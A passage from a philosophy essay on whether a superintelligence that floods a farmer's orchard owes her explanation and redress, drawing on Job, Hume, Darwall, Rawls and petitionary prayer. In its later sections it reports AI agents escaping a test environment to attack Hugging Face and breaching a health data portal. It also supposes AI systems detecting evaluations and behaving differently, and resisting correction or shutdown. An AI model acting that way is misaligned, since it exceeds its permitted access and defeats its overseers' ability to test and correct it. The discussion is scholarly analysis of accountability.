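- So it cannot be fitting to blame God.
- Nobody can be blameworthy unless there are possible circumstances in which it would be fitting to blame them.
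- Nobody who cannot be blameworthy can do wrong.
- So God cannot do wrong.

Almost all theists accept the opening premise. Even those who think God's feelings change as he deals with people believe that his virtues, standards and ultimate intentions towards people do not change.

Hunt defends the next premise by arguing that blame aims to change the character of the person blamed. In one example, Finn tells off his neighbour Winnow for stealing his mail, and a week later she promises never to do it again. If she now understands why it was wrong and would be ashamed to repeat it, Finn's blame should greatly diminish. If she has merely realised that she might not always get away with it, he can go on blaming her as much as before. On this view, blaming someone whose character cannot change achieves nothing. Hunt compares such blame to a puffin that flies home to breed in the middle of winter.

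A superintelligence with perfect and permanently fixed values might use this argument against Mara. But the argument requires only that God's character be fixed, not that it be good, so it would apply equally to an unchangeably cruel god. Hunt allows ethical judgments about God, so people could presumably call this god cruel, yet on this argument it could torture them forever without doing anything wrong. That is very hard to believe. More plausibly, whether someone has done wrong doesn't depend on whether blame could improve them.

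Blame is also only one part of holding someone answerable. Hunt grants that Finn might want an apology, his mail or compensation as well as a change of heart. Pufendorf argued that people can be accountable only if they can hold themselves accountable, and that ability requires much less than a character that can change. An agent with nothing left to learn could still recognise that it owed Mara an explanation.

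### Job asks for a hearing

In the Book of Job, God allows Satan to kill Job's children, destroy his wealth and cover him in sores, to test whether his piety will survive. Job never learns of the test. His friends assume he must have sinned and urge him to repent. Job knows he has done nothing to deserve this, and he wants to argue his case. In chapter 9 he complains that God is not a man he could meet in court, and that no arbiter has authority over them both. Job says he would speak without fear if God put away his rod.

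On a recent reading in the philosophy of religion, Job's complaint is about domination. The political philosopher Philip Pettit holds that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in the other's choices at will and with impunity. A kind slave owner who never interferes still dominates his slaves, because only his own will restrains him. Job's accuser is also his judge, and Job learns of the case against him only after the punishment has begun. He cannot appeal to a higher court or leave the jurisdiction.

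God's goodness might even make matters worse, because someone who believes that God is perfectly good cannot accuse him with a clear conscience. A superintelligence with a nearly perfect record could have a similar effect on Mara. Like Job's friends, her neighbours might tell her that it must have had a good reason to flood her land, and she might agree before asking what the reason was.

God eventually answers Job from a whirlwind, with a long speech about creation that never mentions the test. Morriston (1996), in *God's Answer To Job*, notes that some readers, including Thomas Hobbes in *Leviathan*, take this to mean that God is in the right simply because he is supremely powerful. If so, anything powerful enough would be in the right, including a superintelligence that flooded orchards for fun. Morriston also mentions a problem with this interpretation, which is that Job had recognised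 God's power all along.

Job then seems to back down. In the traditional translation, he despises himself and repents in dust and ashes, although Morriston reports that most authorities now think he despises only his earlier words. But God is angry with Job's friends. Political Theology's *Calling God to Account* stresses a passage that church readings often skip, in which God tells the friends that they have not spoken rightly of him, as Job has. This praise would be odd if it had been out of place for Job to complain at all.

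Immanuel Kant, in his 1791 essay on the failure of all philosophical attempts at theodicy, the defence of God's justice in the face of evil, argues that God finds in Job's favour because Job is sincere. Kant thinks that no human being has the insight to show whether God governs the world justly. Job's friends pretend to have it. They talk as if God were listening and they cared more about his favour than about the truth, whereas Job says what he thinks.

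Sincerity doesn't entitle Kant's Job to a reply, and he believes that God does as he wills. But this defence still helps Mara against her neighbours. She can honestly say that the flood looks to her like a wrong, even if she doesn't understand the hydrology, while her neighbours are vouching for calculations they don't understand either.

Job ends up with twice as much livestock as before and ten more children, who do not replace the ones who died. He gets something like redress but never an explanation. In the Robert Frost play that Morriston quotes, God finally explains, "I was just showing off to the Devil, Job." Job replies that he had expected a reason beyond his understanding. Someone who refuses to explain himself may be hiding a reason just as poor.

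### Claims that nobody can enforce

The standard reply to Hume is that a claim can be valid even if its holder can't enforce it, as the claims of enslaved people were. If claims depended on the power to make resentment felt, the people who rose against slavery in 1791 in what is now Haiti would have had no claims against their enslavers until they were armed.

The history of slavery does not really test Hume's view, because his argument concerns a power "firmly established in nature", and slave owners needed whips, patrols and laws to hold down people who were their equals in body and mind. He makes a similar point about women, who he says are commonly able to break up men's confederacy against them. A better test is a victim who truly cannot retaliate. Suppose a burglar robs a dying man who has no family or friends and will not live until morning. The burglar will never feel the effects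 of anyone's resentment, yet he seems to have done the man an injustice as well as an unkindness.

Hume could say that rules of property must be general to be useful, so they cover the dying man along with everyone else. But then they protect someone who has no power of his own, as the law does in Baier's example of children. Hume then needs a further reason why the rules could not also protect a weaker species, and so let it complain of injustice and not merely of unkindness.

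Even if Mara's claim is valid, the superintelligence can ignore it without consequence. She could still take the 40,000 dollars as her due, without having to be grateful, and her neighbours would have a reason to take her side if it never came. The superintelligence would also have a reason to pay, which would matter a great deal if it cared about what it owed. If it did not care, her claim would protect her no better than Hume's creatures were protected. The reply therefore refutes Hume's denial that the weak can have rights, but it does not refute his prediction, as Baier reads it.

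### An agent that is made and makes mistakes

Defences of God do not carry over to a superintelligence, even one in a similar position. Theists usually count perfect goodness as part of what it is to be God, but whether a machine is good is a question of fact. Complaints like Mara's are some of the evidence on that question, so nobody can dismiss them on the ground that the machine is good. Its defenders might say that it is good by a higher standard than the human one. John Stuart Mill rejected the same defence of God. In a passage Morriston quotes, Mill refuses to call any being good who is not what he means by the word when he applies it to his "fellow creatures".

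Theists can also say that humans should not expect to understand God's reasons, so their failure to see a good reason for a disaster does not show that there was none. This is a fair point if God never makes mistakes. A superintelligence might also have reasons that Mara could not follow, but some of them might be wrong. Perhaps it chose her land because an old survey showed scrub where the orchard now stands. Mara might be the first to notice the error, so even a far superior agent has some reason to listen to her.

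Hunt's argument also applies only to an agent whose character could not change under any possible circumstances. He says that blaming a brother so dishonest that he will never reform may be fruitless but is still fitting, because it is at least possible for him to be honest. A machine with locked values would be more like the brother than like God, since its makers could have given it different values.

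Retraining the superintelligence would not satisfy someone who blames it, however. Hunt says that removing the part of Winnow's brain that lets her steal would not give Finn what he seeks in blaming her, because she has to change by understanding and accepting his complaint. Hunt also thinks it unfitting to blame beings that cannot care about being blamed, and a superintelligence might be one of those. Whether Mara could fittingly blame it would then depend on what sort of mind it had rather than on how far it surpassed her.

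Job had no arbiter because nobody could appoint one over God. People who build a machine may be able to appoint one over it, such as a court with the power to halt its projects, at least while the machine is too weak to stop them. Unlike Hume's creatures, who were powerless by nature and had no part in making their masters, humans would have built the superintelligence and held some power over it before it gained so much over them.

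## The view that the demand belongs to the makers, not the machine

The people who build a superintelligence may be the ones who have to answer for it. When a dam bursts and floods a farm, the farmer wants an explanation from the engineers and money from the owners, and she wants nothing from the dam. On this view, Mara is in the same position, and the company that built the machine owes her an account of the flood and perhaps 40,000 dollars.

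### Resentment with nobody to receive it

The argument runs as follows:

- A person can validly make a demand only of an agent with second-personal competence, which can recognise her authority and hold itself to the demand.
- A machine can produce everything such an agent would say and do, but it only simulates these abilities.
- So nobody can validly make a demand of a machine.

The first premise is Darwall's, and it applies to resentment too, because resenting someone involves making a demand of them. In his 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*, the British philosopher P. F. Strawson pointed out that people tend to stop resenting someone who hurt them once they learn that he was hypnotised or severely deluded. They take what Strawson called the objective attitude, and think about how to manage or treat him. If the argument is sound, this is always the right attitude to a machine, so Mara's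 anger makes sense when directed at the company but not at the machine.

The second premise is harder to defend. Suppose the superintelligence sends a letter with the money, saying that it is sorry and ought to have warned her. If the company trained it to write such letters because they calm people down, she would get the same letter whether or not the machine acknowledged anything, so the letter is poor evidence that it did. But this doesn't show that the machine acknowledged nothing, so the premise needs further support.

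*Beyond Personhood* (Dai, 2024) applies to AI systems three conditions that the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set for holding an agent morally responsible. The agent must face a choice between right and wrong, be able to judge the options, and have the control needed to choose between them. Dai allows that AI systems may come to represent complex moral judgments, but doubts that they have the control. That doubt seems fair for a chatbot whose advice other people carry out, but a superintelligence that can move a river has plenty of control.

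*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) starts from the idea that accountability exists to maintain or improve society, and concludes that only humans should count as moral agents. But complaining to a machine could serve that purpose too, if the machine corrected its mistakes as readily as the judge who reads every appeal. The paper's better point is that the makers' design choices can themselves be moral acts if they affect how likely people are to mistake a machine for a moral agent. If a company's machine writes moving apologies for a flood, the company should be ready to answer for both the flood and the apologies.

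### The psychopath as a test case

The same doubt arises about some humans. Clinical psychopaths show little remorse or empathy, but many can talk about right and wrong as well as anyone. Suppose one of them cheats his business partner. He can tell her that he broke a promise, that she has every right to be angry, and what a decent man would do next. Perhaps none of this moves him, and he says it because saying such things usually gets him what he wants.

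Psychologists disagree about how well psychopaths understand morality. Most people think it would be fine to talk in class if the teacher allowed it, but still wrong to hit another child. James Blair found in 1995 that psychopaths in British secure hospitals condemned both acts regardless of what the teacher said. In 2012, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues gave more than a hundred prison inmates a list of acts and told them how many of these people consider wrong even without a rule. Inmates with high psychopathy scores picked out those acts about as well as the others did. So psychopaths may well know which wrongs don't depend on anyone's permission. Neither study could show whether that knowledge gives them a reason to act.

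The philosopher Gary Watson argues that people can rightly call a psychopath cruel but cannot hold him accountable, because he is unable to see other people's interests as giving them claims on him. Others reply that he knows the rules and chooses to break them, and courts rarely treat psychopathy alone as an excuse. Even if Watson is right, the cheated partner keeps all her authority to make demands. She can still sue, and her friends still owe her whatever they owed her before. If the superintelligence is like the psychopath, Mara is still entitled to make demands, but this particular agent cannot recognize them as claims on it.

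The comparison with the psychopath doesn't settle what a machine would need, because he neither feels the force of other people's claims nor reliably respects them when he could profit by ignoring them. These two failings usually go together in humans, so it is hard to tell which of them matters for competence. A machine could have only the first, feeling nothing but still keeping every promise it made.

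### Fairness without feeling

The philosophers Ned Howells-Whitaker and Seth Lazar think such a machine could be a person. *Artificial Persons* (2026) starts from Rawls's later work, in which anyone with two "moral powers" is a full and equal member of society in questions of political justice. The first is the capacity for a sense of justice, which means understanding fair terms of cooperation, applying them and acting from them. The second is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of one's own good. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a machine with no experiences could in principle have both.

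The main obstacle is that Rawls wants citizens to act *from* principles of justice and not merely in accordance with them, which seems to be a condition on their inner states. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar trace this requirement to his worry about people who comply while it suits them and defect when the balance of power shifts. A commitment that holds as circumstances change would rule this out, however it feels from the inside. They suggest testing a machine for such a commitment, for example by placing it in the majority in a simulated vote and then in the minority, to see whether it applies the same principles. A superintelligence would presumably recognise such a test every time, and they concede that a sophisticated system might do so and behave differently.

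By this standard the psychopath fails because he is unreliable, not because he is cold. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think today's language models also fall short. The models can discuss moral philosophy at graduate level but are too inconsistent to act wisely on what they know, which makes them uncomfortably similar to the psychopath.

If the superintelligence had both powers, Mara could demand reasons and redress from it directly. In Rawls's framework, respecting people means accepting a duty to justify one's actions to them in terms they could see as reasonable, at least when those actions involve political power over them. Diverting a river through someone's land probably involves such power. The company would become less answerable for the superintelligence, much as parents become less answerable for their children as they grow up.

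But the machine would also be what Rawls calls a "self-authenticating source of valid claims", so it could make demands of Mara in return, perhaps for a share of the river to cool its computers. The existing principles of justice might not determine what they owed each other. Like Hume, Rawls assumed that people are roughly equal in power and need to cooperate, and neither may be true of a superintelligence. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar hold that such differences affect what each kind of person can claim but not whether they have claims. Mara would therefore have a claim against the machine, but nobody has yet worked out what she could claim.

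A robust commitment also falls short of Darwall's competence. Darwall's man who never steps on anyone's foot, but thinks he answers to nobody for it, has as robust a commitment as anyone could want. Rawls does ask for more, since he says that agents without a sense of justice fail to recognise "the independent validity of the claims of others". One could test for that too. Suppose Mara is too proud to take the 40,000 dollars and tells the machine to keep it, and the machine knows she would be better off with the money. A merely benevolent machine might secretly pay off her mortgage, whereas one that recognised her authority would accept that the claim was hers to waive. Passing this test wouldn't prove that the machine's recognition was more than a simulation, but people rarely have better evidence about one another.

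### A place in a practice

The computer scientist Enzo Fenoglio (2026) thinks it is a mistake to look for the right capacity at all. *Asymmetric Communication* draws on the American philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom asserting something means taking on a commitment that other people can challenge. Brandom calls keeping track of these commitments scorekeeping. On this account, a speaker is committed because of her position among people who keep score, which nobody could discover by examining her alone. A law student might write a better judgment than the judge, but it won't release anyone from prison, because she doesn't hold the office.

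Fenoglio says that whenever people deal with a language model, humans decide whether its output is correct, only humans bear commitments and accountability, and the output counts for something only if humans take it up. He holds that this remains true as models become more capable, although it becomes easier to forget.

If he is right about the superintelligence too, it has produced a text and a bank transfer, but has not explained itself to Mara or made amends. The text can serve as an explanation once she or someone at the company has assessed and accepted it as one, and the transfer can count as compensation if someone who owes her the money takes responsibility for it. The people who set the machine's goals and permissions are accountable to her, even if it acted too fast for them to follow.

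Fenoglio says that having a commitment means being in a position where others can challenge you, sanction you and withdraw your entitlements. He leaves open whether future institutions could put machines in that position. People might set up a court that could hear Mara's suit against the machine itself and take rivers out of its control. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) points out that the law can already treat non-humans as holding rights or duties, and that children have both without being accountable in the way adults are. A legal status for machines could therefore be partial. But a court that could not enforce its orders against a superintelligence would not give Mara much of what Fenoglio requires, and she would still have to direct her demands at humans.

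Fenoglio's account has trouble with unjust practices. Enslaved people, for example, seem to have had a standing that slave owners refused to recognise. Fenoglio accepts that human communities can entrench error and manipulation, but if standing is only what a practice confers, it is unclear what the slave owners were wrong about. This could also be a problem for Mara. A society of superintelligences that challenged and sanctioned one another would seem to have its own practice, which might not include her. Fenoglio would reply that exchanges among machines have no standing until a human takes them up. But these machines would seem to meet his own test, so it is hard to see what disqualifies them other than not being human. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's account protects Mara better, because she has the two moral powers whether or not any practice acknowledges them.

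### Who has had to answer so far

When AI agents have done damage, governments have taken their complaints to the company. In June 2026 an agent belonging to ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the agency that runs the portal until September. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, called the delay utterly unacceptable, although he thought the impact relatively minor because the files held only aggregated statistics. Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the slow disclosure. The agent could hardly have answered that complaint, since it was about the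 company's delay in reporting the breach.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a larger incident in July, when hundreds of the company's experimental agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists two OpenAI organisations and a group of unnamed parties as defendants. It refers to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction, arguing that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment anyway. According to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. In that response, OpenAI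 objects to being held responsible alone but does not shift responsibility to the agents.

The state is suing on behalf of the People of California for an injunction and civil penalties. In Darwall's terms, it is using representative authority, and any claim Hugging Face has to compensation for its own losses is separate.

Fenoglio calls the same attack a human failure of containment, and writes that human institutions detected the breach, contained it and answered for it. According to the California Attorney General, however, OpenAI learned of the attack days later from its victim, and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also alleges that OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. If so, OpenAI is the right party to ask, but it has yet to provide much of what California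 requested.

If machines cannot be addressed because they feel nothing, it is odd to address a company instead, since a company feels nothing either. The 2026 typology of agency reports a view on which a group with a decision procedure can be morally responsible, although a random collection of people cannot. OpenAI can receive a complaint, discuss it and change its policy. Defenders of redirecting the demand to the company can say that this works only because the company includes people who can feel ashamed and hold themselves responsible. That is plausible, but it means Mara's demand needs to reach those people and not just the complaints department's software.

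A developer might try to make its model answerable by telling it that it is. Anthropic publishes a constitution describing the character and values it wants its Claude models to have. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar quote its statement that Claude should benefit its users and, through its work with them, "the world at large". A conscientious curator could agree to that without thinking he answered to anyone. Anthropic comes closer to answerability when it asks Claude, in the same document, not to undermine legitimate human oversight and correction. But accepting correction from overseers is different from being answerable to a stranger whose land you have flooded.

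Even an explicit instruction to answer to everyone might not be enough. A machine that explained itself to Mara only because Anthropic had told it to would be recognising Anthropic's authority, not hers. But children also apologise at first because their parents make them, and most eventually see that they owe the apology to the child they hit. Whether training could do the same for a machine is an open question.

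### When the makers lose their grip

Mara loses little by turning to the company if it can explain why the machine chose her land, keep that from happening again and pay for the trees. Similarly, people bitten by a dog don't usually mind getting the apology from its owner, as long as the owner also buys a muzzle.

With a superintelligence, explanation would probably fail first. The company's engineers might pass on the machine's account of its reasons without being able to check it, so Mara would in effect be getting the machine's explanation rather than the company's. Correction would fail if the machine could resist changes, or if the town depended on it so heavily that nobody dared to switch it off. Compensation could last longest, because a company can pay without understanding what happened. Many legal systems already make the keepers of dangerous animals pay for harm the animals do,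 even when the keepers were not careless. But if the company could only pay, Mara might be flooded every spring and compensated each time.

She could still fairly demand that the makers explain why they built and switched on something they could neither understand nor stop. Their lack of control over the river would not excuse them. A drunk driver may have no control over his car when he crashes, but he is still responsible for getting into it. California's case against OpenAI is partly of this kind, since it concerns the decision to test dangerous models without proper safeguards. Fenoglio is right that this demand stays with the makers however capable the machine becomes.

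But anyone the machine harmed could ask the makers the same question, and Mara would learn nothing about her orchard from the answer. The makers' connection to the harm would also weaken as founders died and companies dissolved. Machines might design their own successors, which the California Attorney General says developers are already rapidly seeking to make possible. After enough generations, the people who built the first machine might be only distantly connected to Mara's flood, as James Watt is to a train crash.

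Under List and Pettit's conditions, the makers could not then be responsible for the choice to flood the orchard, because they could judge whether it was right but would have no control over whether it happened. The machine would have that control. If it also had second-personal competence, Mara could put her question to it. Otherwise, she could still blame people for building it, but nobody would owe her an answer about why the water came to her land and not her neighbour's.

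## The view that a demand met in advance has been honoured

Suppose the superintelligence does have second-personal competence, so that Mara can put her question to it directly. She may have nothing left to ask for, because she has already received the money and the explanation. On one view, this is the best outcome her claims could have. A landlord prefers a tenant who pays on the first of the month to one who pays after three reminders, and he doesn't feel that the punctual tenant has denied him anything. Defenders of this view see no reason to judge a superintelligence differently.

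### What claims are for

Philosophers disagree about what a right does for its holder. According to the interest theory, whose best-known recent defender is Joseph Raz, someone has a right when an aspect of her well-being is reason enough to place another person under a duty. Mara's interest in her livelihood is important enough that anyone who floods her orchard has a duty to make good the loss. Since the duty exists for the sake of that interest, an agent that restores her livelihood has done what her right required, whether or not she asked.

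The rival will theory, which H. L. A. Hart defended, holds that a right gives its holder control over someone else's duty, so that she can insist on it or waive it. Interest theorists reply that babies have rights although they can do neither. A father who feeds his baby daughter before she starts to cry has fully respected her right to food. If rights in general work this way, meeting Mara's demands early is a good way of respecting her rights.

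But adults have interests that babies lack, including an interest in deciding some things for themselves. The superintelligence might work out that Mara would do better with $50,000 worth of irrigation equipment than with $40,000 in cash, and send her the equipment. She could reasonably complain that the choice was hers. An interest theorist can accept this complaint, because choosing how to rebuild one's own farm is also part of living well. The theory therefore supports meeting a demand in advance only when someone else can satisfy the interest behind it.

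The American philosopher R. Jay Wallace offers a defence that doesn't rest on interests. In *The Moral Nexus* (2019), he argues that people owe their moral obligations to particular others, who have matching claims against them. He agrees with Darwall that people have a special standing to complain when someone flouts their claims, but he thinks the claims come first and the standing follows from them. A claim already gives the other person a reason to act, and complaint becomes an issue only if that person ignores the claim.

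Suppose a man has promised to drive his sister to hospital at eight, and by ten to eight he is waiting outside. He is there because she has a claim on him. She has nothing to complain about, but it would be strange to say that he has taken away her standing to complain by arriving early. Conscientious people regularly return books and pay debts before anyone reminds them. If it were disrespectful to act before the other person could demand it, they would be more disrespectful than people who wait to be asked.

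Darwall can accept all of this, since he also thinks that a right gives others a reason to act before its holder claims it. He would add that the brother must see himself as answerable to his sister, which he might not if he came only because he enjoys driving. Darwall's concern is the agent's reason for acting, and someone who acts early can still have the right reason.

### Control held in reserve

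People can control what happens without intervening. Philip Pettit, whose account of domination the recent reading of Job draws on, calls this virtual control. A rider may leave the reins loose and let her horse choose its own way home. She would pull it back if it took a wrong turning, and although on most evenings she doesn't have to, she still controls where it goes. Similarly, if the superintelligence would correct anything Mara objected to, her authority would govern its conduct even in years when she had no objections.

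The comparison is imperfect because the rider holds the reins, while Mara has only the superintelligence's willingness to listen, and it might stop listening. Pettit would hardly count this as control, since she would depend on its goodwill as the slaves of a kind owner do. To have control in his sense, Mara would need something like a court with the power to halt the superintelligence's projects. Without one, she could still have the status, and the superintelligence could still recognise it, but she could exercise it only as long as the superintelligence allowed.

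### Two superintelligences that both pay

Whether the superintelligence recognises Mara's status depends on why it pays her, which she can't tell from the payment. Suppose two superintelligences have each flooded one of her orchards, and each has begun, unasked, to pay her 40,000 dollars in ten monthly instalments. One, the debtor, pays because she could demand the money, while the other, the donor, pays because the money will do her good. The donor would fit well into the kindly world without rights that the philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined.

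After three months, Mara waives both claims, as in the case where she was too proud to take the money. The debtor then stops paying, but the donor continues. If this were a reliable way to tell a debtor from a donor, defenders of anticipation could say that Mara loses nothing when a debtor pays her early.

But a more perceptive donor would notice that Mara hates being overruled, and would stop paying because that would please her. Giving it a way to pay in secret might not reveal that it is a donor, since it might want her wishes to come true whether or not she found out. A better test would separate what she wishes from what she has waived. Perhaps the instalments remind her of the flood and she privately wishes they would end, but she says nothing. The donor would stop paying, while the debtor would continue, or ask whether she wanted to release it, because she has not yet done so.

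A superintelligence could probably predict that Mara would release it from its debt if it asked, but it could not treat this prediction as a release. If you take your neighbour's car without asking, you have taken it without permission, even if you are certain that she would have said yes. So a debtor can meet a demand in advance by paying before the creditor asks, but it cannot treat the debt as cancelled until the creditor cancels it.

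Even this would not expose a donor that had realised how much Mara would prefer a debtor. The donor could act like a debtor in every situation she devised, and would then differ from one only in its reasons.

The test can also go wrong in the other direction, because an agent may act for several reasons at once. *On (Not) Believing That God Has Answered a Prayer* (Embry 2018) describes the same difficulty with prayer. You and your aunt both pray for your mother to recover, and God heals her in answer to you both. He has answered your prayer, even though he would have healed her for your aunt's sake if you had not prayed. *Divine omnirationality, reward and punishment* (Pruss 2011) holds that God always acts on every good reason for what he does, whereas a human might act on only some.

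A superintelligence might likewise pay Mara both because it owes her the money and because she needs it. If she cancelled the debt but said she would still like the money, it would keep paying her, but as a gift. Anyone relying on the test would wrongly conclude that its earlier payments had been gifts too.

### Asking a God who already knows

Philosophers of religion have long asked what point there is in requesting anything from someone who already knows what you want and always does what is best. Stump's *Petitionary Prayer* (1979) sets out the problem in the form that most later writers discuss. Suppose a mother asks God to heal her sick son. A perfectly good and all-powerful God will heal him if his recovery would make the world better, and will not if it would make the world worse, whether or not she prays, so her prayer seems pointless.

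According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Petitionary Prayer*, philosophers usually assume that God answers a prayer only if he does the thing at least partly because someone asked, and would not have done it otherwise. If it was going to rain anyway, the rain doesn't answer anyone's prayer for rain. By this standard, the 40,000 dollars is not an answer to Mara, because she got it without asking.

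The standard may be too strict. Cohoe, in *God, Causality, and Petitionary Prayer*, points out that if his wife asks him to take out the trash when he already plans to, he may do it partly because she asked, although he would have done it anyway. Scott Davison, a philosopher sceptical about petitionary prayer, drops the requirement that the outcome depend on the prayer. Embry reports that he asks only whether the prayer was one of God's reasons. On this looser condition, Mara's claim can be one of the superintelligence's reasons for paying her, even if kindness alone would have led it to pay. But unless an agent can respond to a future demand, her demand cannot be one of its reasons, because she has not made it yet.

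### Answers that come first

Some philosophers think a response can come before the request. *Prayers for the past* (Timpe, 2005) discusses Stump's example of a mother who makes a snack at 3:00 because she believes her son will ask for one when he gets home at 3:30. In Timpe's own example, Allison hears on the morning news that a tornado killed someone near her father's house the night before, and she prays that it was not him. If God knew during the night that she would pray this, he could have protected her father partly for that reason. He would have been acting on what he knew about the future, without changing the past.

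One explanation of how God could know this is middle knowledge, an idea from the sixteenth-century Jesuit Luis de Molina that God knows what every free person would do in any situation. God therefore knows that Allison would pray if she heard the news, and because he arranges the world so that she hears it, he also knows that she will. The philosopher Thomas Flint applies this to prayers about the past. In his version, it matters that Allison does not know whether her father is alive, because this means she would pray in either case. God can then save her father without preventing the prayer he is answering.

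Mara's situation is different because she can see the money. Timpe's definition of an answer in advance requires that someone eventually asks, but paying Mara prevents the demand that the superintelligence is supposedly answering. The superintelligence can therefore respond only to the fact that she would have demanded the money if it had not paid. Timpe argues, against Stump and Flint, that Allison's prayer could be effective even if she already knew her father was safe, provided that God foresaw the prayer. But he admits that knowing her father was safe might leave her little motive to pray, and Mara would have equally little motive to send a bill for money she already had.

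Timpe also thinks that a true belief about what someone will ask for is not enough. The mother would have made the snack even if her son had come home and asked for nothing, so her belief does not depend on what he actually does. For the same reason, a God who knew only that Allison would probably pray would be responding to a probability, not to her prayer. A superintelligence might forecast far better than the mother, but unless its forecasts were infallible, it would be in the same position.

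This would be a serious problem if Mara were making a request like Sioned's, because Ffion had nothing to respond to until Sioned asked her to run the campaign. But Mara would be demanding that the superintelligence meet an obligation it already has. To know that it owes Mara compensation, the superintelligence needs to know that it flooded her orchard, but it doesn't need to predict anything about her. Defenders of early payment can therefore accept Timpe's argument and still say that the superintelligence is answering her claim. On this defence, prediction mainly helps settle details, such as what sum she would accept.

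### Why a good God might wait

Stump thinks that prayer does have a point, because God wants to be friends with people and friendship between such unequal parties is risky for the weaker one. He may lose his own tastes and will and become his friend's lackey. Or he may become lazy and tyrannical, as members of royal families sometimes do. Having to ask helps with both dangers, because it makes him admit that he needs help, which he may not get, and it keeps his friend from taking over his life.

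In Stump's main example, a teacher notices that a student is putting off writing a paper. If the student asks for help planning the work, the teacher can give it without trouble. If the teacher phones the student at home with a schedule, the student is likely to say something like "Who asked you?", and Stump thinks this is healthy and just. A student who meekly accepted the schedule would have taken a first step towards unhealthy dependence.

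However, the teacher is offering a favour, and people do not normally say "Who asked you?" to someone who is paying them back. If the teacher had promised to return the student's last essay by Friday and returned it on Thursday, the student could not call this meddling. Stump's argument would apply to a superintelligence that redesigned Mara's farm for her, but less readily to one that paid what it owed. It might still have meddled in working out the figure. To know that she would claim 40,000 dollars rather than 35,000, it might have had to study her accounts and temperament, and she could fairly ask what business it had doing that.

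The philosopher David Basinger objects that a good God could not make people ask for everything. In *The Puzzle of Petitionary Prayer*, Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder (2010) develop his objection by comparing God to a parent. A parent may reasonably wait for a child to ask for a toy, but it would be monstrous to withhold food or warm clothes until she asked. The Howard-Snyders agree that the value of prayer alone does not justify withholding such basic goods. They reply that God may have other reasons, which people cannot discover, for permitting terrible suffering, and that if he does, he may also let some basic goods depend on prayer.

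That reply would do little to excuse a superintelligence. If it withheld Mara's compensation until she asked, nobody should assume it had a good reason they could not discover. Her livelihood is also more like food than a toy, so Basinger's objection favours paying her at once.

Stump accepts a similar view. She imagines a father with one child who often asks him for things and another whose severe disabilities prevent him from knowing that he has a father. She thinks a good father will meet the second child's needs unasked, but will make it one of his first concerns to enable the child to ask. On this model, the superintelligence should pay Mara immediately and make sure she knows who paid her, what the money is for and how to object.

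Asking might still add some value. The Howard-Snyders argue that when God lets some good things depend on prayer, people become more responsible for their own and other people's welfare. They compare this to a mother who could buy her son a book about spiders but instead takes him to the shop to find one and ask for it. This gives him more control over what he reads. Choi (2016), in *Is Petitionary Prayer Superfluous?*, argues that God need not always give his creatures as much good as possible. Prayer lets him reward those who trust him, lets people show love for those they could not otherwise help, and gives the person praying evidence that God cares for her.

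Davison (2011), in *On the Puzzle of Petitionary Prayer*, doubts that the added responsibility amounts to much. He compares the person praying to someone who puts the last straw on a camel's back after about ten thousand others have each added one, while the camel's owner can still decide whether it will carry the load. Responsibility also brings blame, and people may torment themselves with the thought that a friend would have lived if they had prayed harder. Compensation schemes have a similar problem. If people must apply for what they are owed, those who are ill, frightened or badly informed may go without and then blame themselves.

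Pickup, in *Answer to Our Prayers*, shows how rarely any added value would matter to what God does. Let m be the value of some event if God brings it about unasked, m + n its value if he brings it about in answer to a prayer, and v the value of its not happening. A God who always does whatever is better will act because of the prayer only if:

m ≤ v < m + n

Prayer makes no difference if m is greater than v, because he acts anyway, or if m + n is not greater than v, because he does not act either way. Suppose that not paying Mara is worth 0, paying her unasked 100, and paying her on demand 105. A superintelligence choosing between paying and not paying would pay her whether or not she asked.

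Pickup concerns whether an event happens at all, but an agent can also choose when to act. If the superintelligence were sure that Mara would ask next week, it could wait and obtain the 105, minus whatever she lost through the delay. So anticipation involves no net loss only if n is no greater than the loss from waiting. That seems likely when she needs the money to eat, and less likely when she is comfortable and would like to have her say first.

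### A petition is not a demand

Most people who pray for rain do not claim that God is bound to send it. Cohoe, following Thomas Aquinas, says that asking God for something is like asking an equal or a superior, who may refuse, and unlike commanding an inferior. Mara is not commanding an inferior either, but she does claim that the superintelligence is bound to comply.

Some philosophers think that requests can bind too. The Howard-Snyders describe a man working at home who sees his neighbour at the kerb with a suitcase, waiting for a lift that is obviously late. The man has no more reason to offer a lift than to go on working, so he does nothing wrong by staying at his desk. When the neighbour rings the bell and asks for a lift, the man learns nothing new, but it would now be wrong for him to refuse. The Howard-Snyders report Geoffrey Cupit's explanation that someone who makes a request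 trusts the other person to care about it and risks looking foolish if the other person does not.

Davison doubts that this extends to God. He imagines a child asking a scientist to do something entertaining with an expensive machine instead of finishing an important experiment. The scientist should be polite but need not seriously consider the request, because she already knows what is best. A superintelligence might see Mara as the child, but if it has flooded her orchard, she is more like the machine's owner asking for it back.

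Because of this difference, the man at his desk would have been doing his neighbour a kindness if he had offered him a lift before the bell rang, whereas the superintelligence is giving Mara what is already due when it pays her early.

The argument that asking is pointless is also weaker against demands than against petitions. According to the Howard-Snyders, people cannot really petition someone if they think their words will make no difference. "I know this won't affect what you do, but please pass the salt" sounds like a joke or an insult. But a creditor can seriously demand payment from a debtor she is sure will never pay. Mara's demand could be genuine even if the superintelligence had decided what to do long before she spoke.

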